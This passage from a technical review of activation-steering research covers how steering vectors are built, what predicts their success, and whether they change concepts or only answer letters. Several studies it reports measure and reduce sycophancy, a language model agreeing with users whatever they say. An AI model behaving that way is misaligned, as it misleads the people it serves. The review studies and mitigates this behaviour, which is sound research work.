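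The third method, DoLa, favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one, without adding a vector. The idea is that factual knowledge enters the prediction in later layers. DoLa's inventors had reported results only for the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models on TruthfulQA, using the best settings for each. Accuracy rose in two models (from 26 to 32 percent in Llama 7B and from 23 to 26 percent in Pythia 6.9B), stayed the same in five and fell in three. In several models that they examined layer by layer, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers started to rise at the same layer, so comparing late layers with early ones does little to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

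They also looked for a property of the models that would explain these differences, but found no clear pattern in the number of layers or attention heads, the vocabulary size, or the context length. They found none for a second stage of pre-training either, though they could check this only in OLMo, whose developers had published intermediate versions. Nobody can yet predict from a model's specifications whether these methods will work on it, so a result from one model is weak evidence about another.

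### Behaviour tasks and knowledge tasks

Reliability also depends on the kind of task. *Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) automates a method much like CAA so that it runs on any labelled set of multiple-choice questions. In the version described here, the model first answers the training questions. For each one it gets wrong, the code writes two prompts, one with the correct answer and one with the answer the model chose. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations at the last token of these prompts, pointing from the model's wrong answers towards the correct ones.

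Cui and Chen chose the layer and strength on a second set of questions and measured accuracy on a third. They repeated everything 15 times with different random seeds. Of the 18 tasks, ten tested social bias, three tested moral judgement, one tested sycophancy (agreeing with users whatever they say), one was TruthfulQA, and three tested knowledge and reasoning. The table shows selected results for two of the three models, Nous Hermes 2 (based on Mistral 7B) and an 8-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model. Changes are in percentage points.

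| Task | Nous Hermes 2, unsteered | Change | DeepSeek's Llama, unsteered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias: race and gender | 68% | +17 | 58% | +14 |
| Bias: disability | 65% | +8 | 52% | +6 |
| Morality: common sense | 70% | +1 | 56% | +10 |
| Morality: duties | 56% | +14 | 56% | +1 |
| Sycophancy | 54% | +30 | 70% | +33 |
| TruthfulQA | 53% | +17 | 34% | +23 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 78% | +1 | 63% | +4 |
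| ARC Challenge (science) | 77% | 0 | 62% | +4 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 51% | 0 | 32% | +4 |

Averaged over the three models, steering improved scores on all 15 bias, morality, sycophancy and truthfulness tasks. Some tasks showed no clear effect in individual models, such as moral duties, where DeepSeek's Llama gained one point. On the three knowledge and reasoning tasks, only DeepSeek's Llama improved consistently. The third model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, changed by about one point at most. DeepSeek's Llama had the lowest unsteered scores on all three tasks, so part of its gain may come from answering in the expected form more often rather than from better knowledge or reasoning.

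Cui and Chen point out that adding a fixed vector changes far fewer numbers than training does, which may explain why it can alter a tendency more easily than it can improve reasoning. A vector that is the same for every question also cannot contain the answer to any particular one, so it can only change how the model uses what it already computes. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with the trained vectors of Sinii and colleagues, which improved mathematical reasoning, in part by producing a better first word. The limit may therefore apply only to mean-difference vectors, not to all fixed vectors.

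Steering clearly raised accuracy in these tests, but the size of the largest gains is less certain. For sycophancy in DeepSeek's Llama, the unsteered accuracy and the gain add up to 103 percent, so the two figures cannot describe the same set of answers. The paper also gives two different averages for sycophancy and TruthfulQA together, 34.8 and 42.5 points.

The sycophancy and TruthfulQA vectors also did the most damage to performance on other tasks, which Cui and Chen measured with MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Accuracy fell by an average of 21 points with the sycophancy vectors and 13 with the TruthfulQA vectors, across the models and three ways of building the vectors. Cui and Chen had chosen the strengths using only results on the target task, trying values as high as 32 for sycophancy and 8 for TruthfulQA. When they capped the strength at 5, the average loss was 9 points.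 Most of the other vectors lowered accuracy only slightly, though those for moral duties lowered it by about 6 points on average.

Steering also helped when the prompt already contained ten examples that the model had got wrong, raising accuracy by about 3 points on the bias tasks and by 16 to 18 on sycophancy and TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, a steered version of the chat model Vicuna 7B scored 14 to 22 points higher than an unsteered version fine-tuned on TruthfulQA. This comparison used only one publicly available fine-tuned model, which may not have been a strong one.

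### Two predictors of success

It would help to know before running an experiment which behaviours will respond to steering. Braun looked for signs of this in the activations used to compute the vector. The thesis uses 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, and the model is again Llama 2 7B Chat.

The first predictor is agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences dᵢ and the steering vector v:

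agreement = (1/N) × Σ (dᵢ · v) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

The table shows two invented behaviours with four pairs each.

| Pair | Behaviour 1: difference | Cosine with v | Behaviour 2: difference | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 0.89 | (5, 3) | 0.86 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | 0.89 | (5, −3) | 0.86 |
| 3 | (2, 1) | 0.89 | (−1, 4) | −0.24 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0.89 | (−1, −4) | −0.24 |
| Mean | v = (2, 0) | 0.89 | v = (2, 0) | 0.31 |

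Both behaviours produce the same steering vector, so we can't tell them apart by its direction or length. For behaviour 1, v summarises every pair well. For behaviour 2, the differences for half of the pairs point slightly away from v and lie mostly in the second number, which v leaves unchanged. We would expect steering with v to work on questions like the first two, but to do little or even have the opposite effect on questions like the last two.

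The second predictor is how well the two classes of activations separate along the steering direction. Braun projects every activation onto v, which turns it into a single number, and compares the numbers for the target answers with those for the other answers. The discriminability index does this in units of the spread. In its usual form it is

d′ = (m₊ − m₋) / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the two means and s₊ and s₋ the two standard deviations. If both classes follow a bell curve with the same spread, a threshold halfway between the means classifies 69 percent of the activations correctly at d′ = 1 and 98 percent at d′ = 4.

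Pairs of activations can differ consistently along a direction even when the two classes are poorly separated. Suppose the activations for three questions have projections of 0, 4 and 8 with the other answer and 2, 6 and 10 with the target answer. Every pair differs by exactly 2, but the classes overlap: the target answer to the first question (2) lies below the other answer to the second (4). Here d′ is only 0.5. If the projections were instead 0, 0.5 and 1 for the other answers and 2, 2.5 and 3 for the target answers, every pair would still differ by 2, but d′ would be 4. Adding 2 would then move every activation from the other answers' range into the target answers' range, whereas in the first example those ranges largely overlap.

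Braun found that better separation and higher agreement were both associated with more reliable steering, and concluded that steering vectors are unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

To test whether different prompts would produce better vectors for the difficult behaviours, Braun built vectors from seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in clearly different directions, but the seven types performed similarly overall. A behaviour that was hard to steer with one type of prompt also tended to be hard to steer with the others. This suggests that the difficulty comes more from the behaviour, or the questions about it, than from the wording of the prompts.

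### Do the predictors hold for other models and behaviours?

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extends this work to six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets, of which 26 concern personality and opinions, five truthfulness and seven safety. The researchers used half of each dataset to build the CAA vector and compute the predictors, and the other half to measure steerability, the slope that Tan and colleagues introduced.

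One of their predictors is the same agreement measure. Another is a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of the target class + total variance of the other class)

The discriminability index uses only the spread along v, while the SNR uses the spread in all directions. If v has length 2 and each class has a total variance of 8, the SNR is 4 / 16 = 0.25. The table shows how strongly these measures correlate with steerability. For comparison, it includes the intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many dimensions the difference vectors fill.

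| Model | SNR | Agreement | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.25 |

Braun's result for agreement therefore holds in newer models from three families. Across all the models, the SNR has a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so a linear fit accounts for about 58 percent of the variance. That is enough to rank behaviours roughly, but some will still respond much better or worse than predicted.

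Each data point is one dataset at one layer, so the correlation could come mostly from differences between datasets or between layers. With the effect of the layer removed, the correlation for the SNR was 0.74, so better-separated behaviours were easier to steer at a given depth. With the effect of the dataset removed, it was also 0.74, but the rank correlation fell to 0.56, so the SNR is somewhat less dependable for ordering the layers within one behaviour. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the data points provide less independent information than their number suggests.

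Part of the correlation may also arise because a longer CAA vector v tends to produce a steeper slope and because the length of v appears in the SNR. To check this, the researchers correlated the SNR's numerator and denominator separately with steerability on the personality datasets. The full ratio correlated more strongly with steerability than either part did in five of the six models, so length alone does not explain the result.

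They then tested what the predictors measure, using artificial activations with a known true direction for the behaviour. The cosine similarity between the CAA vector and the true direction correlated at 0.91 with the SNR and at 0.90 with agreement. Poor separation was therefore a sign that the CAA vector was poorly aligned with the true direction.

This suggests a different explanation from Braun's. In the artificial data, a correct direction always exists, but noise prevents CAA from finding it. In Braun's account, no single direction represents the behaviour well. Cleaner or more plentiful data could solve the first problem but not the second. The artificial data can't show which explanation is right, because they were constructed to contain a correct direction. Braun's comparison of seven prompt types fits Braun's account somewhat better, because changing the prompts did not fix steering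 for the difficult behaviours. But if all seven types shared the same noisy questions, noise would also explain this result.

The evidence that these predictors work for unseen behaviours is only indirect. Splitting each dataset in half tests them on new questions about the same behaviour. A stricter test would fit the relation on some behaviours and use it to predict how others respond before steering them. The correlation for the SNR is encouragingly similar in all three groups of datasets, at 0.58 to 0.81 for personality, 0.69 to 0.86 for truthfulness and 0.77 to 0.90 for safety, depending on the model. A researcher with a new behaviour can therefore use a low SNR as a warning, but there is no established value above which steering will work. All of these results concern CAA and multiple-choice questions, and because they are correlations, they don't show that improving the separation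 would make a behaviour easier to steer.

### Reducing sycophancy with borrowed vectors

A reliable effect should be larger than the effect of an arbitrary disturbance. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for sycophancy in two larger models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. They wanted to know whether a vector must come from data about the behaviour it is meant to change. They took vectors for a sceptic, a devil's advocate and a judge from a library of general roles published by other researchers. Each vector is the difference between the model's activations while playing the role and while acting as its usual assistant. For comparison, they built a CAA vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

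The test consisted of 300 philosophical questions. In each, the user states an opinion, and the model chooses between two answers, one of which agrees with the user. Every question appeared with its answers in both orders, because Gemma chose option A 93 percent of the time. The answer margin is the log-probability of the agreeing answer minus that of the other. Without steering, the margin was 1.01 for Gemma, which agreed with the user in 59.7 percent of cases, and 3.00 for Qwen, which agreed in 84 percent.

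All the vectors had length 1. Kelkar and colleagues used separate questions to choose the strength, which was 2,000 for Gemma and 200 for Qwen. The sign was negative for CAA because its vector points towards sycophancy. As a control, they applied ten random vectors at the same strengths. The table shows the change in the margin and the percentage-point change in how often the model agreed.

| Vector | Gemma, margin | Gemma, agreement | Qwen, margin | Qwen, agreement |
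|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Sceptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random, at the roles' strength | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |
| Random, at CAA's strength | −0.22 | −0.5 | −1.10 | −5.3 |

On average, the three role vectors reduced the margin 68 percent as much as CAA did in Gemma and 98 percent as much in Qwen, even though they were nearly perpendicular to the CAA vector (cosine similarities between −0.17 and 0.17).

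Compared with random vectors, the role vectors had a convincing effect in Gemma and a less convincing one in Qwen. In Gemma, random vectors barely moved the margin, and each role vector's effect was at least 2.5 standard deviations beyond their mean. In Qwen, random vectors on average lowered the margin about two fifths as much as the role vectors did, and more than half as much as CAA did. Their effects also varied so much that those of the role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the mean. Qwen started with a strong preference for agreeing, so any disturbance that weakened its preferences in general would also lower the margin. The statistical tests would not detect this, because they compared steered answers with unsteered ones.

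The measures also diverged for the judge vector in Qwen. It lowered the margin nearly as much as the sceptic vector did, but reduced agreement by only 4.4 points, about as much as random vectors did.

A model could also become less sycophantic by contradicting everything. Kelkar and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. With the sceptic, judge or CAA vector, Qwen gave the correct fact in all 16 cases, as it did without steering. With the devil's advocate vector, it did so in 13, and the other three answers reached no conclusion. The test was small, and the only grader was an AI system that was not blinded to which vector had produced each answer.

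A role's name did not reliably predict its effect. Vectors for agreeable roles, such as a peacekeeper, did not clearly make the models more sycophantic. Vectors for two critical roles, a scientist and a contrarian, reduced sycophancy in both models, but Gemma had to be steered towards these roles and Qwen away from them. Kelkar and colleagues left these two out of the main comparison for that reason, so the averages of 68 and 98 percent cover only selected roles. Anyone who uses a role vector to change another behaviour still needs data on that behaviour to set the vector's strength and sign.

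### Switching the language of an answer

Steering vectors differ much more clearly from random vectors when the goal is to change the language in which a model answers. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) studied two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and generated more than 1.26 million texts. To find a direction for each pair of languages, Srivastav recorded activations for 20,000 pairs of translated sentences, computed the 150 directions along which the activations varied most, and chose the one that best separated the two languages. Srivastav measured separation as the difference between the two languages' means relative to their spread, which is essentially Braun's second predictor.

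The test used different sentences. Steering from English to Chinese at layer 18 of the Qwen model's 24 layers, with a strength of 5, produced texts in which 99.4 percent of the characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7 percent for random vectors of the same length. Steering from Chinese to English reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0 percent to 0.1 percent, while random vectors reduced it only to 86.6 percent.

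Even this strong effect depended on which layer Srivastav applied the vector to. Steering from English to Chinese failed in Qwen's early layers and met strong resistance at layer 12, but worked well in layers 17 to 23. Steering from Chinese to English met no such resistance. Steering from English to Spanish worked in layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21. Llama was easier to steer in its early layers, but random vectors applied to its late layers also changed the language of some of the text. In both models, steering at the last layer tended to produce repetition loops.

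Srivastav also tested whether the models need the direction, by setting each activation's component along it to the average over both languages. For Chinese prompts in Qwen, doing this at the early and middle layers had almost no effect. At the last layer, it cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0 to 17.6 percent, and the model mostly answered in English. In Llama, the share fell similarly, from 93.4 to 26 percent. The models often still answered in Spanish after the same change, so they probably represent Spanish in more than one direction.

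The measurements cover the text's language and repetitiveness, but not whether the answer kept its meaning. Most of the published samples are fluent. In one English prompt, a diabetes researcher warns that his work is at an early stage. The unsteered model identifies the researcher and his position. The steered model answers in Spanish, but the first word is misspelled, and the answer includes a hope that the information will be useful and a request to explain what the question is about.

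## Does a changed answer show that the intended concept was changed?

Suppose a vector for immediate reward makes a model choose "(B) 10 dollars right now" over "(A) 100 dollars after a week". The model may now give more weight to immediate reward. But the vector may also have made the letter B more likely, whatever option it stands for, or disturbed the model enough to flip a weak preference. It may have changed a related trait, such as a tendency to contradict the user. Or it may have raised the score of one answer at the end, leaving the earlier computation unchanged. Each of these changes could produce the answer B, so telling them apart requires tests in which they would lead to different answers.

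### The letter or the meaning

One such test changes which letter stands for which answer. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) call their version Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*. They build a vector using one assignment of letters to answers, then apply it to held-out questions under every possible assignment, keeping the vector, its layer and its strength fixed.

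Their main dataset, NormBank, contains behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. Gao and colleagues built CAA vectors from pairs of such contexts, using the activation at the last token before the answer. Answer A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. The difference between the activations for the chef's and engineer's prompts therefore includes the change from A to C as well as the change from "taboo" to "expected".

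The engineer's question can also be asked with new letters, so that A means expected, B means taboo and C means normal. The vector should raise B relative to A if it encodes the meaning, but C relative to A if it encodes the old letters. In this example with invented logits, the vector adds 2 to the logit of the answer it raises and subtracts 1 from the logit of the answer it lowers.

| | A (expected) | B (taboo) | C (normal) | Answer | A minus B | C minus A |
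|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1 | 3 | 2 | taboo | −2 | 1 |
| Vector carries the meaning | 3 | 2 | 2 | expected | 1 | −1 |
| Vector carries the old letters | 0 | 3 | 4 | normal | −3 | 4 |

In the last row, the vector lowered the score of "expected", which it was meant to favour. Gao and colleagues measured both kinds of change in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length. The table gives averages over the models and three pairs of labels, in units of log-probability.

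| A, B and C stand for | Change following the old letters | Change following the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

Both explanations predict the same change with the original letters, so testing only those letters would have made the vector look very successful. In the last two rows, where every label has a new letter, the vector moved the answers slightly away from the intended meaning.

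In these prompts A was always the first option and C the last, so the vector might have followed the option's position instead of its letter. To separate the two, Gao and colleagues also shuffled the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. The effect followed the identifier more than the position in all four models. It also weakened with unfamiliar identifiers, falling in Mistral 7B from 4.68 with A, B and C to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and 0.32 with digits. Unlike the other models, the Qwen model gave answers in this larger test that followed the meaning (2.20) more than the identifier (1.55).

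The unsteered models classified only about half of the contexts correctly, and guessing would get a third right, so confusion about the new letters might explain the result. But the result also held for the 309 pairs that models had solved under all six assignments.

Whether steering follows the meaning or the old letters also depends on the task. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, steering followed the old letters in three models and again followed the meaning in Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, which asks whether an action is bad, ok or good, the average effect followed the meaning under all five new assignments. The choice of layer may explain part of this difference. In three of the four models, Gao and colleagues steered at about half depth for Social Chemistry 101 and at three quarters depth for the other tasks. When they applied the NormBank vectors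 at half depth, the effect also followed the meaning slightly more than the letters.

Even copying a model's complete activation can transfer an answer letter. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) copied the activation from one multiple-choice prompt into another and checked whether the model then chose the option in the same position as in the first prompt. The model did so in 75.3 percent of cases when both prompts used the original letters, but in only 7.3 percent when the second prompt labelled its options with digits. Without any edit, the figure was about 32 percent. In 44 percent of the cases with digits, the model answered with the first prompt's letter, although it was not among the options.

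Scoring written answers avoids the problem with answer letters, but it can give a different result. Gao and colleagues reproduced three of Panickssery and colleagues' published vectors for Llama 2. They had language models score the written answers from 0 to 10 and checked a sample against human ratings. The refusal vector produced a large gain on multiple-choice questions but no clear change in written answers (−0.13). The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice margin but raised sycophancy in written answers by 1.11 points. Only the hallucination vector worked in both formats.

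### A bias on the output

A vector that favours a letter might change how the model reaches its answer, or it might act almost directly on the letters' logits. To find out, Gao and colleagues computed which small changes to the activation most affect the differences between the logits of A, B and C. They summarised these changes in 4 to 16 directions per model and split the NormBank vector into a part within these directions and a remainder. The part within them had 15.4 percent of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3 percent of the letter effect, while the remainder kept 1.0 percent.

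At these layers, little effect remained once the letter effect was removed. The remainder moved the answers towards the intended meaning even less than the full vector did, so it was not a cleaner vector for the concept. A vector recorded at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, also had almost no effect on either the letter chosen or the meaning of the answer.

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, give an example where an output bias looks like better reasoning. They asked Llama 3.2 1B Instruct whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model always answered that it follows, so it was almost always right on pairs like "Alice is a friend of Bob, so Bob is a friend of Alice" and always wrong on pairs like "Alice is married to Bob, so Alice is married to Alice".

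Yuan and Vlachos subtracted the model's average activation on failures from its average activation on successes, and added the difference at layer 13 of 16. When they did this only for questions whose correct answer was "contradiction", accuracy rose from 0 to 100 percent. When they applied the same vector to questions the model already answered correctly, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 percent, because the model now answered "contradiction" when there was none.

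The way the vector was built explains this. On the contradiction questions, the model succeeded when it said "contradiction" and failed when it said the opposite, so the difference between successes and failures largely reflects the two labels. Adding a constant to the label's logit, without changing any activation, had much the same effect on three other reasoning datasets.

In a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering raised accuracy on the questions without contradictions from 45.2 to 74.2 percent and reduced the number of false contradictions. A constant push towards "contradiction" would have done the opposite, so that explanation is convincing only for the Llama model.

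### Editing a value that the model goes on to use

To show that an edit changed the computation and not just the answer, researchers need to know what the model should do next with the edited value. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, designed a task where this is known. The model reads a list of moves and writes down the state after each one. The state includes a bit (0 or 1) that depends on the order of the moves. Each move either flips or keeps the bit, depending on the rest of the state. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on two versions of the task with different rules, which correspond to the groups Q8 and D8.

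They then edited the activation at the token where the bit had just appeared, at layer 12 of 28, but left the written text unchanged. The edit added the average difference between activations for the two values of the bit, restricted to 16 directions. For example, the text might show 0 while the edit changes the internal value to 1.

| Next move | Next bit, computed from the written 0 | Next bit, computed from the edited 1 | Next bit under a fixed push towards 1 |
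|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Keeps the bit | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A model that computes from the edited value answers 0 after the first move and 1 after the second. A fixed push towards either answer can't produce this pattern.

The model's next bit agreed with the edited value in 80 percent of cases for Q8 and 91 percent for D8. After edits of the same kind in random directions, it agreed in about 2 percent of cases, because the model continued from the written value. The model's answer also depended on the move, fitting the actual move more often than a different one by 57 percentage points for Q8 and 68 for D8.

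The edit might still have carried over an already computed answer along with the state. To test this, Shih and colleagues copied an activation from another run in which the state had the edited value but the next bit was different. The model's answer fit the move in its own prompt in 80 percent of cases for Q8 and 90 percent for D8, and matched the other run's answer in the rest.

They also traced how the edited value reached the next step. In Q8, blocking one attention link in layer 22, from the edited token to the position where the model predicts the next bit, removed 94 percent of the effect. The effect was more spread out in D8, where blocking four links removed 69 percent of it. The main results were stronger in Mistral 7B, where agreement with the edited value reached 93 and 94 percent.

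This is strong evidence that the edit changed a value that later computation used. But the behaviour depended on training the model to write down every intermediate state. In the original model and in one that had learned to give only the final answer, the same edit left agreement at chance. Researchers can't apply the test directly to targets such as sycophancy, because there is no known rule for what should happen next.

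### Function vectors and the model's own activations

Shih and colleagues next compared this edit with function vectors, which sum the outputs of selected attention heads. A function vector for the Q8 task produced the intended next bit in 64 percent of held-out cases, not far below the direct edit's 80 percent. However, the two interventions changed the activation in different ways. The function vector's cosine similarity with the direct edit was only about 0.25, and at most 13 percent of its squared length lay in the 16 directions that the direct edit used.

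They then tested whether function vectors reproduce the activations a model has when it does a task normally. The tasks were turning verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating from English to Spanish in Llama 3.1 8B. Every prompt had ten worked examples, which had the right answers in the normal version. The shuffled version swapped the answers among the examples, so that the task was no longer clear.

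They steered the model on the shuffled prompts and measured how much the margin for the correct answer rose. As a reference, they replaced the last token's activation with the activation from the normal prompt, at the steering layer and every later layer. This made the model choose the correct answer on all 64 prompts, and its effect is set to 1 in the table.

| Change to the last token's activation | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
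|---|---|---|
| Normal activation at all remaining layers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Normal activation at the steering layer only | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector scaled to the natural change | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Natural change scaled to the function vector's length | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Function vector for another task, same length | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random vector, same length | 0.18 | −0.32 |

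The natural change is the difference between the activations for the normal and shuffled prompts at the steering layer. The function vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When Shih and colleagues shortened it to the size of the natural change, it had almost no effect. So successful steering in these two cases didn't recreate the model's normal activation at that point.

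In Llama, only the function vector for the past-tense task produced the past tense. In Qwen, a function vector for a different task worked at least as well, so adding a large vector in any of several directions could produce the past tense.

These results cover only two combinations of model and task, which Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked well there. The mismatch may also depend on the layer. They added the vectors at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama but built them from the outputs of attention heads in later layers, so the normal activation at the steering layer could not contain those outputs. The model may also store the task at other tokens or spread it over several layers.

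Two further tests covered more tasks. In the first, Shih and colleagues added a function vector and subtracted it at a later layer. If the model had quickly converted the vector into a lasting representation of the task, the effect would have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the model, at roughly layer 22 or later in Qwen and layer 18 or later in Llama.

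In the second test, the prompt assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, and the researchers then swapped the labels. Part of the vector's effect depended on this assignment, and in both models that part favoured the incorrect label. Another part favoured the same label before and after the swap. A vector that meant "give the correct answer" would have favoured the correct label both times.

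### Many directions for one behaviour

If different vectors can produce the same answers, the answers alone can't reveal which direction the model itself uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical argument for this. For a small steering strength,

logits after steering ≈ original logits + αJv

where the matrix J (the Jacobian) describes how strongly each logit responds to each number in the activation. If some vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then v + v₀ produces the same logits as v. So does v plus any multiple of v₀, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

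Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the answer margin depends only on the first, rising by 2 for each unit it increases. Adding (1, 0), (1, 5) or (1, −3) to the activation then raises the margin by 2. A researcher who sees only the margin can't tell which of these vectors matches the concept.

The proof explicitly assumes that the model's functions are smooth enough for the approximation, that the prompts vary enough for different degrees of the trait to produce distinguishable activations, and that steering can affect the logits. It also requires J to map at least one direction to zero. This isn't guaranteed, because a model has far more logits than an activation has numbers, so every direction could affect some logit. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that many directions have very little effect, which makes the vectors only nearly equivalent.

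J also changes from prompt to prompt. If the margin on a second prompt rises by 1 for each unit of either number, then (1, 0) raises it by 1 and (1, 5) raises it by 6. The two vectors had the same effect on the first prompt but have different effects on the second. Only directions that have no effect on any prompt remain undetermined, and there may be far fewer of those.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B Instruct. They added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to each steering vector and scored the generated texts with classifiers. The difference from ordinary steering averaged 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 that they treat as negligible. This result would show little if the steering vectors were much longer than 1, because the added vectors would then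 barely change them. In a further test, some differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7, even on prompts like those used to build the vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute these larger differences to noisy classifiers.

They also compared mean-difference vectors with vectors along the direction in which the activations varied most. Their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. This comparison is informative only where both vectors clearly change the trait, because two ineffective vectors would also give similar scores.

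The logits themselves were not equivalent. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector v moved the logits 85 to 105 percent as far as steering did in Qwen, and 54 to 84 percent as far in Llama. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that replacing v with a random vector changed the logits even more. But replacing v with a perpendicular vector of equal length moves the activation 1.41 times as far as adding that vector to v. From geometry alone, we would therefore expect adding the vector to change the logits 0.71 times as much as replacing v does, and Qwen's ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. The experiments therefore support a weaker claim than the one in the proof, namely that many vectors can produce similar scores for a trait while changing the rest of the output in different ways.

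Researchers can narrow the choice by using more varied prompts and measuring more of the output than one trait. Relabelling the answers, as in Gao and colleagues' test, excludes vectors that work by promoting a particular letter. Using a task with a known next step, as Shih and colleagues did, excludes vectors that only push the model towards an answer. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest requiring the vector itself to be, for instance, sparse, statistically independent of other factors, or stable across different kinds of text. They did not test whether these constraints would single out one direction.

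### How much of an effect belongs to one direction?

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, measured how similar a vector has to be to a given steering vector to have the same effect. They built a CAA vector to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B and compared it with 960 other vectors at layer 28. Vectors of the same length can disturb a model to very different degrees, so the researchers adjusted each vector's strength until it changed the next-token probabilities on neutral prompts by about the same amount.

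The comparison included three kinds of vector, with 320 of each. The first kind pointed in random directions. The second was also random, but limited to the eight directions along which the activations varied most. Luo and colleagues made the third kind by reversing a random selection of the pairs used to build the CAA vector, which was meant to remove the link with sycophancy and keep everything else.

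The CAA vector shifted the score for non-sycophantic answers by an average of 4.23 over 128 questions. Random directions shifted it by 1.12, or 26.5 percent as much, so about a quarter of the effect could come from a general disturbance of the same size. No vector of the first two kinds had as large an effect as the CAA vector, but four vectors with reversed pairs had a larger one. The result therefore missed the significance threshold that Luo and colleagues had fixed in advance (an adjusted p-value of 0.016 against a limit of 0.01).

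Those four vectors, however, were similar to the CAA vector, with cosine similarities between 0.80 and 0.93. If two pairs have the differences (4, 1) and (3, 2), their mean is (3.5, 1.5). Reversing both pairs gives the opposite direction, and reversing neither gives the original, so half of all random reversals leave the vector on the same line. With more pairs, exact matches become rare, but strong similarity can remain common if the pairs largely agree. In Luo and colleagues' data, a quarter of the vectors with reversed pairs had a similarity above 0.5. The CAA vector's failure to beat them is therefore weak evidence against it.

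The rows below show how the effect varies with similarity across the full set of vectors. Each row averages over the vectors in one similarity range, except the last, which is for the CAA vector alone.

| Average cosine similarity with the CAA vector | Share of its effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |
| 1.00 | 100% |

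Direction matters, since opposite vectors have opposite effects. But a vector with a similarity of only 0.30 has almost three quarters of the full effect. Nearly all random vectors have a similarity close to zero, so outperforming them does not show that only one direction works. Luo and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the main results, and it covers one behaviour at one layer of one model.

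Luo and colleagues' full test also required the vector to do better than the controls on the questions where it worked worst. The vector failed this part against all three kinds of control vector because steering lowered the score on some questions. Luo and colleagues had not established how sensitive this part of the test was. A vector for continuing English text in French did pass the full test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, although even a slight violation of the statistical assumptions could undermine the results.

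### Side effects on related behaviours

A steering vector against sycophancy should make a model correct users who are wrong without making it contradict those who are right. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 scientific facts, one with a mistaken user and one with a correct user. They scored the model's preference for the correct answer once by comparing complete response choices and once by comparing possible continuations of the text.

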